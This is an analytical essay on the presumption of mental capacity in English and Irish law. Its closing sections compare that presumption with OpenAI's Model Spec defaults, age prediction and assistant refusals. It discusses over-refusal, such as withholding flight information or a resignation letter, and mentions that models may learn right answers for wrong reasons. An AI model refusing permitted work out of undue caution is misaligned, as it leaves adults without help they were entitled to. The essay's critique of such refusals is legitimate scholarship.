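Several interviewees said they first make an "informal" or "soft" assessment, then make a "formal" one or call in an expert if they are still in doubt. This resembles the distinction in the 2022 draft Code between considering capacity and assessing it, and it seems a sensible way to use limited time. But McWilliams and colleagues point out that the Act does not recognise two grades of assessment. If a care worker starts making a resident's decisions for her after an informal assessment, that assessment needs to have covered the whole functional test.

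Interviews like these can reveal motives that official records would not, since few people would write in a file that they had presumed capacity to save money. They cannot show how often this happens. The interviewees described their own and their colleagues' practice, and nobody observed them at work. McWilliams and colleagues also interviewed no patients or carers, who might have described the same meetings differently. Answers can also depend on how researchers put the question. In the survey, 77% of professionals were at least moderately concerned about undue influence, yet the interviewees, many of whom came from that survey, said they rarely encountered it.

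### How many patients lack capacity, and how many staff notice

To find out whether staff miss people who lack capacity, researchers have to assess patients themselves and compare the results with what the staff thought. Raymont, Bingley and colleagues did this in *Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors*, published in 2004, before the Act existed. Over 18 months they recruited 302 consecutive patients admitted to hospital with acute medical problems. They assessed 159 of them using a clinical interview and the MacCAT-T, the structured interview that Banner criticised, and judged that 50 (31%) lacked capacity. The clinical teams had recognised only 12 of the 50.

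Of the other 143 patients, 71 refused to take part or did not speak English. Raymont and colleagues estimated that at least 40% of all 302 patients lacked capacity, so they evidently counted the remaining 72 as lacking it (50 + 72 = 122, or 40% of 302). The true figure could be higher, because some of those who refused may also have lacked capacity.

In the researchers' judgment, the teams missed about three in four of the interviewed patients who lacked capacity. Probably few of the teams had deliberately relied on the presumption. More likely, the patients agreed to treatment and gave a busy doctor no reason to check. That may often have done no harm, but it matters if a patient had a real choice, for instance between an operation and palliative care, and nobody helped them make it.

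Hidden incapacity may be much rarer elsewhere. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, a study of 195 patients on acute medical wards, 52 could not consent. But 38 of these were unconscious, unable to communicate or too impaired to give their name or date of birth, which doctors are unlikely to overlook. Psychiatrists assessed the other 157 and found that 14 (9%) lacked capacity, compared with 31% of the patients Raymont and colleagues interviewed. The studies differed in their patients, methods and assessors, and any of these could explain the gap.

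Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, pooled results from many studies of medical and psychiatric patients. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* summarises an earlier review of 37 studies in psychiatry. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* instead uses the assessments that staff had recorded in patients' notes.

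| Source | Patients | Share lacking capacity |
|---|---|---:|
| Raymont and colleagues | Acute medical inpatients | At least 40% |
| *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* | Acute medical inpatients | 27% |
| Lepping, Stanly and Turner | Medical patients | 34% |
| Lepping, Stanly and Turner | Psychiatric patients | 45% |
| *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* | Psychiatric patients deciding about treatment | 29% (median) |
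| *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* | Psychiatric admissions with a recorded assessment | 64% |

In their review, Lepping, Stanly and Turner found no statistically significant difference between medical and psychiatric patients in how often they lacked capacity. Staff who look for incapacity mainly on psychiatric wards are therefore likely to miss many cases on medical wards.

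The last row of the table stands out because staff chose whom to assess. They had recorded an assessment for only 14% of admissions with schizophrenia and 6% of those with a personality disorder. If they picked the patients whose capacity they had most reason to doubt, a high proportion of those patients would be expected to lack capacity, and the 64% figure cannot be applied to everyone else on the ward. The records cannot show how many of the unassessed patients lacked capacity.

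The records show that a diagnosis is an unreliable shortcut for judging capacity. Even in this selected group, about a third of the patients with schizophrenia and 71% of those with a personality disorder were not found to lack capacity. Yet more than half of the assessed patients who were in hospital voluntarily did lack it. Staff may have been too reassured by these patients' agreement to be there.

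### Whether assessors agree

All these percentages depend on the assessor. McWilliams and colleagues cite a study of 55 newly admitted psychiatric patients in which assessors agreed closely about capacity to consent to treatment, both when two of them interviewed the same patient separately and when clinicians watched a film of one interview and formed their own opinions. Agreement was more modest in another study, in which experienced psychiatrists judged whether 188 people with Alzheimer's disease could consent to take part in research.

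The first result is encouraging, particularly because the assessors held separate interviews and could ask different questions. But it comes from a research project on one kind of decision. A social worker who has spoken to the neighbours and a doctor who has read the brain scan may disagree because they have different information. In four of the 27 London reviews, staff had struggled to reach a confident or agreed conclusion. Assessors can also agree and be wrong. If two psychiatrists both assume that nobody in their right mind would refuse dialysis, they will agree that every patient who refuses it lacks capacity.

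Some disagreements reach the Court of Protection. Ruck Keene and colleagues studied 40 published disputes from the court's first ten years and found that 70% of the people concerned had a learning disability or dementia. Judges discussed whether anyone had taken practical steps to support the person in only 23 of the 40 cases. That seems low, given the Act's support principle, but a judge may have considered support without mentioning it, and had less need to mention it if they were going to find that the person had capacity anyway.

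Judges responded when the Court of Appeal stressed in 2013 that a person lacks capacity only if an impairment causes their inability to decide. From that year, a larger proportion of judgments addressed this causal link.

Ruck Keene and colleagues also discuss a study by Paula Case, who examined 57 health and welfare judgments from 2007 to 2015 and found that a third referred to the person's "lack of insight". The phrase may have been harmless in many of them, but Theis later warned assessors about it in CT's case.

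Published disputes are unusual, and findings about them depend heavily on how researchers select cases. In the 40 English disputes studied by Ruck Keene and colleagues, judges found that the person had capacity in 13. In New Zealand, which also has a functional test, Alison Douglass examined 94 relevant unreported cases from 2010 to 2015 and found only one in which the court made a final finding of capacity. This difference doesn't show that New Zealand's judges are more paternalistic, because the studies covered different kinds of cases. Ruck Keene and colleagues chose cases in which someone contested the person's capacity, whereas few of the New Zealand judgments analysed capacity in depth, and many cases settle before a judge rules. An English study of uncontested applications might produce results much closer to New Zealand's.

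### Rules, training and resources

The evidence points to mistakes in both directions. Some professionals wrongly leave people alone, like a social worker who presumes capacity and closes the file. Others wrongly step in, like a nurse who asks the patient's mother instead of the patient. In both cases, nobody sits down with the person and applies the test for capacity. Weakening the presumption of capacity would probably reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second.

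The wording of the Act may still be partly to blame. Section 1 requires professionals to assume capacity but doesn't specify when to check it. It also limits what they may conclude from an unwise decision, without setting out what they should do about one. One lawyer whom McWilliams and colleagues interviewed complained about this, and thought that a professional faced with an apparently unwise decision should "put the brakes on" and ask whether the person has capacity and whether anyone is pressuring them. The Code of Practice gives advice on this, but staff are more likely to remember a short principle than a long code.

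Ignorance explains some failures. Preston-Shoot and colleagues describe agencies that did not know they had to assess capacity, and others that argued over whose job it was. One service that managed people's money left assessments to the council, then complained that the lack of them was hindering its work. Staff also failed to recognise executive dysfunction in people who spoke well. Training could correct these mistakes, though perhaps not if it only means learning the Act by heart. A clinical psychologist told McWilliams and colleagues that assessors had "rote learned" the lists of principles and abilities, and so paid no attention to coercion, which is on neither list.

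Reviewers in the national analysis criticised training in 23% of the 229 cases, staffing or workloads in 27% and management in 31%, according to the Local Government Association. In London, a lack of resources played a part in 13 of the 27 cases, including one in which a council refused to pay for more care although the existing care did not meet the person's needs. These figures cover only what reviewers chose to mention, so they do not show which cause matters most. The causes are also hard to distinguish from a case file, because a rushed assessment by someone who knows the law can look the same as a careful one by someone who does not.

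Money and time seem to explain misuse of the presumption better than ignorance of the law does. Presuming capacity requires no immediate spending or staff time, while an assessment takes hours and may leave the service responsible for protecting the person and making decisions for them. Training on the Act will not change those pressures. By contrast, a nurse who believes that parents can consent for their adult son is mistaken about the law, and someone could correct that in five minutes.

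Little evidence shows which remedies work. The Mental Capacity Report describes Nina Jacob and colleagues' review of research on capacity training in care homes. They concluded that one standard course does not suit such varied staff and residents, and that few researchers had studied how to design or deliver anything better. This is a large gap, because care homes are among the places where staff assess capacity most often.

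Professionals rarely use structured tests. Only 9 of the 611 professionals whom Ariyo and colleagues surveyed used a tool designed for assessing capacity, and none of the 44 interviewees referred to the ones that researchers use. Their reluctance is understandable, because somebody has to choose a pass mark for a test, and a mark that sorts most people correctly may still misclassify an individual patient. One doctor pointed out that a woman in labour, frightened, short of sleep and on opiates, might do badly on a psychometric test and yet be perfectly able to decide about a caesarean. Interviewees were more hopeful about tests of executive function, which might pick up problems that don't show in conversation. But a psychologist warned that some people do well on those tests too, even though everyone who knows them can see that they are not coping.

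Raymont and colleagues suggested a more modest use of testing, to screen patients for cognitive impairment and look more closely at those who do badly. Hospitals already have quick tests for this but do not always use them. *Improving the Completion of Mental Capacity Act (MCA) Assessments* reports on 65 patients aged 70 or over, with an average age of 85, at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. Staff carried out or attempted a short memory and orientation test within three days of admission for 43 of them, and never did for 15. A low score would give a doctor a reason to ask a patient who agrees to everything what she thinks she is agreeing to, though it does not show that she lacks capacity.

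Another approach is to make poor assessments harder to defend. Draft government guidance on Down's syndrome, summarised in the Mental Capacity Report, proposed in 2025 that a finding of incapacity might be invalid if the assessor could not show they had used suitable aids, such as pictures or simplified text. This would put some pressure on professionals to take the support principle seriously. It would not help people who are never assessed, because they would have no finding to challenge.

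For that person, the most useful change may be to make professionals explain why they relied on the presumption. A social worker who closes a case could be required to record any doubts she had about the person's capacity and why they did not justify an assessment. Managers could then send an independent assessor to visit, soon afterwards, a random sample of people whose cases were closed this way and another of people whom staff had found to lack capacity. McWilliams and colleagues want researchers to observe assessments as they happen, which would help to explain the mistakes. Random checks would also show how common each kind of mistake is and whether training or smaller caseloads made it rarer.

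## Why presume capacity, and the case against testing it

Most of the professionals whom McWilliams and colleagues interviewed approved of the presumption of capacity, although some complained that other professionals used it as an excuse. At least three arguments support the presumption. One supports the unwise-decision rule equally well and, taken to its conclusion, implies that nobody should be able to rebut the presumption. A fourth argument supports only the unwise-decision rule.

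### Knowing one's own interests

The best-known argument, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is that adults usually do better when others leave their decisions to them. Mill thought that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and care more about how their lives go. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case, and they easily mistake their own tastes for another person's good.

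In a footnote, Mill also called the evidence that courts of his day accepted for declaring people unfit to manage their affairs "both contemptible and frightful". By his account, lawyers pried into the small details of a person's daily life and showed juries anything unusual as a sign of insanity.

One objection is that people may know themselves poorly in the cases where someone questions their capacity. A woman who thinks £5,000 is a week's pension does not understand her finances better than her son does. Healthy people can also be wrong about how they will feel after a serious injury, as the consultant in Ms B's case pointed out. Mill could accept the first point, because he excluded children and anyone who still needed care from others. His argument depends on what is usually true, so it supports a presumption that evidence can rebut.

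Mill's argument about knowledge gives the unwise-decision rule only limited support. Observers should hesitate before calling a choice unwise, because they may not know what the person cares about. But if the choice is bad for the person, even by the person's own standards, the argument gives no reason to respect it.

### Equal standing

Adults may owe it to one another to treat each other as decision-makers, whether or not this makes anyone's life better. This argument assumes that no adult has natural authority over another, and that making someone prove their competence before their choices count treats them as an inferior. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities notes in *General comment No. 1 (2014)* that laws once denied many women legal capacity, particularly when they married. Even if a husband managed his wife's money very well, that would not have made the arrangement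 fair to her.

One argument supports both the presumption of capacity and the right to make unwise decisions. Healthy people turn down good medical advice and lend money to friends who are unlikely to repay it, without losing the right to decide. If someone with schizophrenia lost that right for doing the same, she would have less freedom to make unwise decisions than healthy people.

It is hard to explain what makes adults equal in this respect. If it is their ability to decide, a person who lacks the ability has no claim to the same treatment. If it is simply that they are human, evidence about their ability should not matter, and no test could justify taking a decision away from them. The UN Committee takes this second view. A defender of the Mental Capacity Act might answer that people owe each other trust to begin with, as they owe a colleague the assumption that he is honest, but that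 evidence can override that trust.

### Justifying power

Surgeons who sedate a woman and amputate her leg against her will are using force. People who want to use power over someone should have to justify it, and that person should not have to prove that she should be left alone. The burden should also fall on the hospital because it has lawyers, experts and the medical notes, while the patient may be frightened, ill and in bed. If she had to prove her capacity, she could lose the right to decide just because she was too tired to argue.

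However, a person left alone by the state may still be under someone else's control. If a council stays away when a son threatens his elderly parents, they remain under his control. Professionals can also use the presumption of capacity to avoid work, in which case it protects them more than the person. The best reply is that these are reasons to investigate, as the Court of Appeal required in TDB, and to make the son justify his power too, but not to make his parents prove their capacity.

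The argument about power supports only the presumption. A doctor could accept the burden of proof and then try to meet it by showing that the patient's choice would kill her. Ruling that out requires a separate argument that the badness of a choice does not justify overriding it. The argument about power also does not settle how much proof is enough, which depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is.

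### Choosing badly

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg supplied such an argument in *Harm to Self* (1986), which distinguishes *hard* from *soft* paternalism. A hard paternalist would protect adults from the harmful results of their choices, even fully voluntary ones. A soft paternalist would interfere only when a choice was not voluntary enough to be the person's own, or temporarily, to find out whether it was. Mill's passer-by, who pulls a man back from a bridge because he may not know it is unsafe, is a soft paternalist.

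Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. He compared a person's authority over their own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A neighbouring country may not invade just because it would govern better. If people had a right to make only wise choices, the real authority would belong to whoever decided which choices were wise.

This is the most direct argument for the unwise-decision rule, but it does not establish the presumption of capacity. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg reversed that presumption for some dangerous choices. He argued that certain acts are so unlikely to be chosen by anyone in their right mind that others may intervene and require proof that the choice is voluntary. He also proposed a sliding scale, on which riskier choices have to be more voluntary. So he might have sympathized somewhat with Daniel Francis's proposal to presume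 that people asking for an assisted death lack capacity. But once someone had shown that their choice was voluntary, he would have let them go ahead, however unwise others thought it.

One objection is that a single bad choice can prevent all later ones. C, the patient in the King's College case, had a good chance of recovering and making her own decisions for decades. If running one's own life is so valuable, perhaps others should have kept her alive so that she could do it for longer. Feinberg would reply that sovereignty is not something other people should maximise on a person's behalf. That is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who thinks staying alive can matter more than making one's own decisions.

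His argument also requires someone to know that the choice is voluntary. Rosslyn Wolff lived alone in London, hoarded, smoked and often failed to take her diabetes medication. She turned down most offers of help. In October 2021 the professionals involved noted no concerns about her capacity, only "ongoing risk presented by her unwise decision making". She died the following January in a house fire probably started by smoking materials. Her son argued that the state had owed her a duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect her life. In *R (Parkin) v HM Assistant Coroner for Inner London (East)* (2024), Mrs Justice Collins Rice disagreed because "the autonomy of properly autonomous individuals must in the end be respected".

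The judge relied on Wolff's "confirmed competence". But 39 Essex Chambers found a press report of an earlier hearing which suggested that nobody had formally assessed her capacity in relation to self-neglect and hoarding. Her son's lawyer accepted that she had capacity, so the judge may have had no reason to question it. If the professionals had only presumed her capacity, they did not know that her choices were voluntary in Feinberg's sense. They also had some reason to check, because doctors had twice detained her under the Mental Health Act in 2021 before they realised that high blood sugar was causing her confusion.

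### The objection from disability rights

The arguments so far leave the presumption open to rebuttal, which many disability-rights campaigners oppose. They rely on Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, under which people with disabilities have "legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". States must give them access to support in exercising that capacity and must provide safeguards against abuse.

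Article 12 leaves unclear whether one person may ever decide for another. *Realising Article 12 UNCRPD in Ireland*, a paper by Ireland's National Disability Authority, quotes legal scholars who think agreement required this ambiguity, because some governments would not have signed a treaty that clearly abolished guardianship. At least 14 states, including Canada, Australia and Norway, have entered reservations or declarations about the article.

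In General Comment No. 1, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the experts who monitor the treaty, concluded that states must abolish substitute decision-making. The Committee distinguishes legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights and duties, from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills. Those skills vary, but in its view everyone has legal capacity simply by being human, and a lack of skill never justifies removing it. A state may restrict legal capacity only on grounds that apply equally to everyone, such as bankruptcy or criminal conviction. The Committee's interpretation carries weight but does not bind Irish courts, as the National Disability Authority explains.

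The Committee therefore rejects the functional test along with the status and outcome approaches, for two reasons. First, states apply it in a way that discriminates against people with disabilities. The 2005 Act is open to this criticism because only someone with an impairment can lack capacity under it. Even if Parliament dropped that requirement, people with dementia would still fail the test far more often than others, and the Committee objects to discriminatory effects as well as discriminatory wording.

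Second, the Committee objects that people who use the test presume they can accurately assess the inner workings of the human mind. The frontal lobe paradox and the disagreements between assessors partly support this objection. But an imperfect test may still be better than none, and in at least one study of psychiatric patients, separate interviewers agreed closely.

The Committee later changed one word of the General Comment. It had defined substitute decision-making by three features:

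- someone removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision;
- someone other than the person can appoint the substitute, even against the person's will;
- the substitute decides according to the person's objective best interests.

In its *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum*, issued in 2018, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities changed the "and" joining the features of substitute decision-making to "or". Under the original wording, a defender of English law could have argued that "best interests" is not a purely objective standard, since judges must consider the person's wishes. That argument no longer helps, because a finding of incapacity about one decision is now enough to meet the definition. Mental Capacity Law and Policy accepts in *CRPD corrections and updates* that the Committee had meant this all along.

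### Supported decision-making

The Committee wants states to replace substitute decision-making with *supported decision-making*. A man with a learning disability might choose a friend to explain letters from his bank and help him reply. The bank would have to give him information he could understand. If the friend ignored what the man wanted, other people could challenge the friend. The support would cost the man little or nothing, and he could end it whenever he liked. The 2005 Act's support principle also requires others to help him, but if the help fails, somebody else may decide for him. On the Committee's view, he might then need more intensive support, but his supporter would never make the final decision.

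Supporters must follow the person's "will and preferences", not their best interests. The Committee does not explain what to do when a person's will and preferences conflict. On one reading, a person's will is their lasting aims, and their preferences are what they want at the moment. A man with diabetes may want to go on living and also want to skip tonight's insulin. His supporter would follow his will by urging him to take it, or his preference by letting him skip it.

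Planning ahead can help, because the man could write down which of the two should prevail. The Committee thinks he should also decide when such instructions take effect, so that nobody has to assess his capacity first. This would work well for some people, but in AW's case nobody could specify clearly enough when her ability to decide would lapse.

Some people cannot express a will. Robert Barnor never regained consciousness after his strokes, and no support could have helped him decide about dialysis. For such cases, the Committee proposes using the "best interpretation of will and preferences" after significant efforts to find out what the person wants. This is sensible if relatives can describe how the person lived and what he said about illness. But somebody has to choose between interpretations, which looks much like substitute decision-making. They must also judge what is in another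 person's mind, which is what the Committee objected to in the functional test. And if a woman has had profound disabilities since birth and has never formed a view about surgery, an interpreter may have little evidence except what most people would want, in which case the answer will be close to her best interests.

Deciding what to do is even harder when someone's clear wish rests on a mistake. One patient Banner discusses refused an emergency caesarean because she denied being pregnant. The Committee opposes forced treatment, even in a crisis, and wants doctors to act only with free and informed consent. A defender of its approach could say that the refusal did not express the woman's real will, since it depended on a false belief about her own body. But to reach that conclusion, a doctor would have to judge that she did not understand her situation, which amounts to applying the functional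 test.

The Committee has a better answer about exploitation. Its signs of undue influence are fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation in how a supporter and the person interact. Protection has to respect the person's right to take risks and make mistakes. This approach focuses on the supporter's conduct, which others can investigate without testing anybody's mind. The law can also forbid people to threaten or defraud anyone, disabled or not. The High Court's power to protect vulnerable adults does not depend on an impairment either, so in that respect it is closer to Article 12 than the 2005 Act is. However, the judge who protected X used that power to override what she said she wanted.

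But people can be exploited without threats. The woman in *Re W* was so eager to please that slight pressure might have been enough to exploit her. Full legal capacity would also bring duties. A lender might be able to enforce a loan that it knew a man with dementia did not understand, unless the law protected everyone from such bargains.

Giving legal effect to the wishes of people who lack capacity can also reduce their protection. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court set aside its 2014 decision about when care arrangements deprive someone of liberty. According to 39 Essex Chambers, it held that a person who lacks the capacity to decide where to live and what care to accept can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of liberty. Article 5 of the European Convention, the right to liberty, then does not apply. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment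 prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* reports that the ruling dismayed disability charities. One reason to worry is that someone who has lived behind a locked door for years may have stopped objecting without ever agreeing to it.

There is little evidence of how a country would manage without any substitute decisions. A 2016 literature review cited by the National Disability Authority found that no state had fully implemented the Committee's interpretation. The Committee was still criticising Finland in 2025 for the large number of disabled people under guardianship, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

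### Ireland's middle way

Ireland has tried to adopt much of this approach while keeping a test of capacity. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act came into force in April 2023. The Act's guiding principles begin much like the English ones, with a presumption of capacity, a support principle and an unwise-decision rule (Irish Law Reform Commission, *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, 2015). The Act also includes a functional test but, unlike the English Act, does not require an impairment of the mind or brain.

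The Act provides three levels of help. A *decision-making assistant* explains information and helps the person communicate, but does not decide. A *co-decision-maker* makes decisions jointly with the person. If neither is enough, a court can appoint a *decision-making representative* to decide for the person. In a case summarised in Decisis' *Discharge from wardship granted as independent co-decision-maker preferred over family involvement*, the High Court chose the middle level, as the person wished and the medical evidence recommended. The judge accepted that the family's views were genuine but would not let them override the Act's principles.

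In Ireland, anyone who intervenes must "give effect", as far as practicable, to the person's past and present will and preferences, whereas a decision-maker in England need only consider the person's wishes. But the Irish intervener must also act "for the benefit of" the person, and the Irish Act does not rank the two duties. Suppose a man who lacks capacity wants to go home to a house where he keeps falling downstairs. His representative could say that living there is not for his benefit, much as an English judge would reason about his best interests.

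The Irish Act does not satisfy the UN Committee, because a representative can still make decisions for someone who did not choose to have one. The government knew this, and when Ireland ratified the Convention in 2018, it reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances and with safeguards. In August 2026 it told the UN that it would continue to allow substitute decision-making (*Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when 'necessary', UN told*, The Irish Times, 2026). Meanwhile, a 2026 Act in the Irish Statute Book applies the presumption of capacity to decisions about adults in acute mental health centres, including those admitted involuntarily.

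The Irish Supreme Court first considered the 2015 Act in the case of a woman it called Ava, who was born in 1996 and has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. According to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*, Ava spent about five years in a psychiatric unit in Galway before moving to a care home in County Meath, far from her mother. She became a ward of court in October 2022, despite objections from her mother and half-sister. Under wardship, an older Irish system that is now ending, the law treats people as lacking capacity for everything. A public official called the General Solicitor managed Ava's affairs.

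The General Solicitor instructed a lawyer to apply for Ava's release from wardship. The lawyer took instructions only from the General Solicitor, although there was some evidence that Ava wanted something different. Ava's half-sister said that Ava wanted her father to be her representative, and the half-sister herself wanted to make decisions about Ava's personal welfare. The High Court instead appointed someone from an official panel, with power over Ava's welfare, property and affairs. The half-sister appealed, arguing that Ava had needed her own lawyer and that the order was too broad because it did not identify particular decisions.

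In October 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles and ordered a new hearing. But it did not accept that Ava should have had a separate lawyer. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) quotes Ms Justice Hyland's reasons. As a ward, Ava could not instruct a lawyer independently. The General Solicitor had no interests of her own in the case and had a duty to find out, as far as possible, what Ava wanted and to tell the court. Hyland blamed the faults on a failure to carry out the Act's obligations, not on "any inherent defect in the representational model itself".

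That is probably right about the Act, since part of the problem came from wardship. But the UN Committee could also cite the case in its own support. Because the law treated Ava as unable to decide anything, she had to rely on the official who made her decisions to tell the judge that she disagreed. A duty to report Ava's wishes is useful only if someone checks that the official has reported them, and in this case that took an appeal by her half-sister. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) has commissioned research on how people are applying the Act, which should help show how often a person's wishes go unreported when no relative is willing to go to court.

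## What AI assistants now assume about their users

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT usually has little to go on except what a user types. It has no medical notes to read and no relative to call. Its developer therefore has to choose a default, which is how the assistant treats a user unless it has evidence to the contrary.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes many of its choices about how its models should behave in the *Model Spec* (2025), a long set of rules and worked examples. The version cited here dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The newest revision, of 18 August 2026, clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and made some smaller changes. The notes list no change to what models should assume about adults.

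### Presuming that users can choose

OpenAI wants to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible, largely by letting users override the instructions it gives its models. Each instruction has one of five levels of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the top two, *root* and *system*. Below them come instructions from developers, the businesses that build on its models, and then from users. The lowest level consists of *guidelines*, which a model should drop if the context suggests that the user would want it to. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate does not have to add that the pirate may swear. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this level, to empower users and "avoid being paternalistic".

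The ability to change a model's behavior is less useful to people who want to take risks than it seems. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives tone and style as examples of guidelines, whereas the company's rules about self-harm and physical danger are at the root level. A user can easily change how a model talks, but not how it should respond to signs that the user's life is in danger.

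Another root-level rule requires models to assume the best of people. They should treat an ambiguous request as well meant, and assume that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. Evidence can displace these assumptions, as it can the presumption of capacity, but they concern what users want and whether they mean well, not whether they are able to decide.

OpenAI also handles doubt differently from English law, which requires a council to look into someone's capacity if it has reason to doubt it during a needs assessment. Under OpenAI's approach, a model that is unsure whether a user has an illegal purpose should usually help, and should never question the user to decide whether to refuse. One good reason for not asking is that anyone with a bad purpose could lie.

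### Risky but lawful choices

When a request seems to go against the user's interests, OpenAI wants its models to behave like a conscientious employee, who may object politely but respects the final decision. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first raising the ethics. If a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, it should help them think it through without answering for them. Someone who asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week should get the facts about overdose and a suggestion of where to find support, without condemnation.

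In the most debatable example, a user who is tired of missing promotions wants to quit tomorrow and asks for help with a resignation letter. The user has previously said that saving for a home and having a stable income are priorities. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant points this out and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI marks a reply that only supplies the letter as a violation.

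This approach has some merit because the model appeals to the user's own goals and not to OpenAI's idea of a sensible career, much as an assessor compares a choice with the person's own history. But people's priorities change, and this user asked for a letter. A model could draft it and mention the house deposit in the same reply, which would inform the user just as well without making them ask twice. The user still has the final say, because OpenAI tells models to respect the decision once the user understands the concern.

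When there is physical danger, OpenAI sometimes reverses the assumption that users are competent. If someone on a video call points at a chainsaw and asks how to use it, the model should assume they are a beginner and recommend professional guidance. If someone is chopping vegetables with a loose grip, OpenAI considers it unhelpful to only recommend a professional, and wants the model to mention the grip. Models have to consider how dangerous an activity is and how much skill it takes, which is a little like the sliding scale that Buchanan and Brock defended for patients. But the user remains free to use the chainsaw whatever the model assumes, and mistaking an experienced forester for a beginner wastes only a few seconds of their time.

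OpenAI is stricter about models that act for users, for instance by booking travel or sending email. The user and the model must agree on the scope of the task, and the model may not go beyond it even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. It may suggest how to handle a quarrel with a colleague but must not message the colleague. If a frightened user reports a stranger outside the house, it should tell them to call the emergency services rather than contact the police itself. Models can warn users and sometimes refuse to help, but OpenAI gives them no permission comparable to section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act, which protects a carer who acts for someone unable to decide.

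### Mania, delusions and self-harm

In October 2025 OpenAI extended its rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. In one *Model Spec* example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow to see the Northern Lights. The model should suggest resting and talking to a professional or a loved one, and should not list flights.

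Flying to Iceland on impulse is lawful and usually harmless. OpenAI treats the trip as a possible sign of illness because of the user's sleeplessness and strange beliefs, not merely because it is unwise. But in OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant withholds help because of these apparent symptoms without asking whether the user knows what the trip would cost or what they would miss at home, as someone applying the functional test would. Whether or not the legal test should apply to an assistant, skipping these questions matters less than it would in a hospital, because the user can find a flight on another website in a minute. For the same reason, the refusal may not protect them much.

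In a more ambiguous example, a user who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy rope. OpenAI wants the reply to address the user's safety and not list any shops. Some people who write this will be moving out and need to tie a mattress to a car roof. They lose a little time and may feel patronised, but listing shops for someone who is suicidal could lead to a death. Because that harm is so much greater, even a small chance of danger justifies the reply.

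When a user expresses a delusion, OpenAI wants models to acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing the belief. If a user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts, the model might ask whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention something the user was thinking, so that the user can test the belief themselves. If the user is also distressed, the model should suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

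### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI reverses the usual presumption for age. Its *Building towards age prediction* said that if the company was not confident about someone's age, it would "default to the under-18 experience" and give adults ways to prove their age. OpenAI announced the rollout on 20 January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the default for uncertain cases more vaguely, as "a safer experience".

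ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, the user's stated age and, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the general topics the user talks about. A prediction can override the date of birth a user gave. It can also change, so an adult who has been using the adult version may be moved to the teenage one, which reduces their exposure to gore, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards. To get the adult version back, they have to verify their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both.

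OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) justifies treating teenagers separately on the basis of their developmental needs. This is a status approach, like the voting age. Such rules are easy to apply when officials know people's dates of birth, but OpenAI has to guess its users' ages.

Neither the January announcement nor the help page gives an error rate, and even a good system could wrongly flag many adults as teenagers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the system flags 90% of the teenagers and 5% of the adults. It would flag 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so one in three flagged accounts would belong to an adult. If the system also treated uncertain accounts as under 18, it would catch some of the ten teenagers it missed but flag more adults.

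That may still be a reasonable trade. The adults can still use ChatGPT for most purposes and can usually correct the mistake, while few teenagers in the adult version will ask for more protection. But the burden of proof falls on these adults only because they resemble teenagers to a statistical model, and the proof may be a picture of their face. OpenAI says it does not receive the picture and that Persona deletes it within seven days. The burden covers only age, so once ChatGPT treats someone as an adult, they do not have to prove that they can make any particular decision.

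### Vulnerability in real conversations

OpenAI's models do not always follow its rules. In tests meant to cover the whole Model Spec, OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for the older GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These overall figures do not measure how often a model lectures a capable adult or misses a crisis. OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. For example, training may lag behind a revision of the rules, or a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

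In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them worked. They used Clio, an analysis tool designed to protect users' privacy, to look for conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on their own values. They called this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

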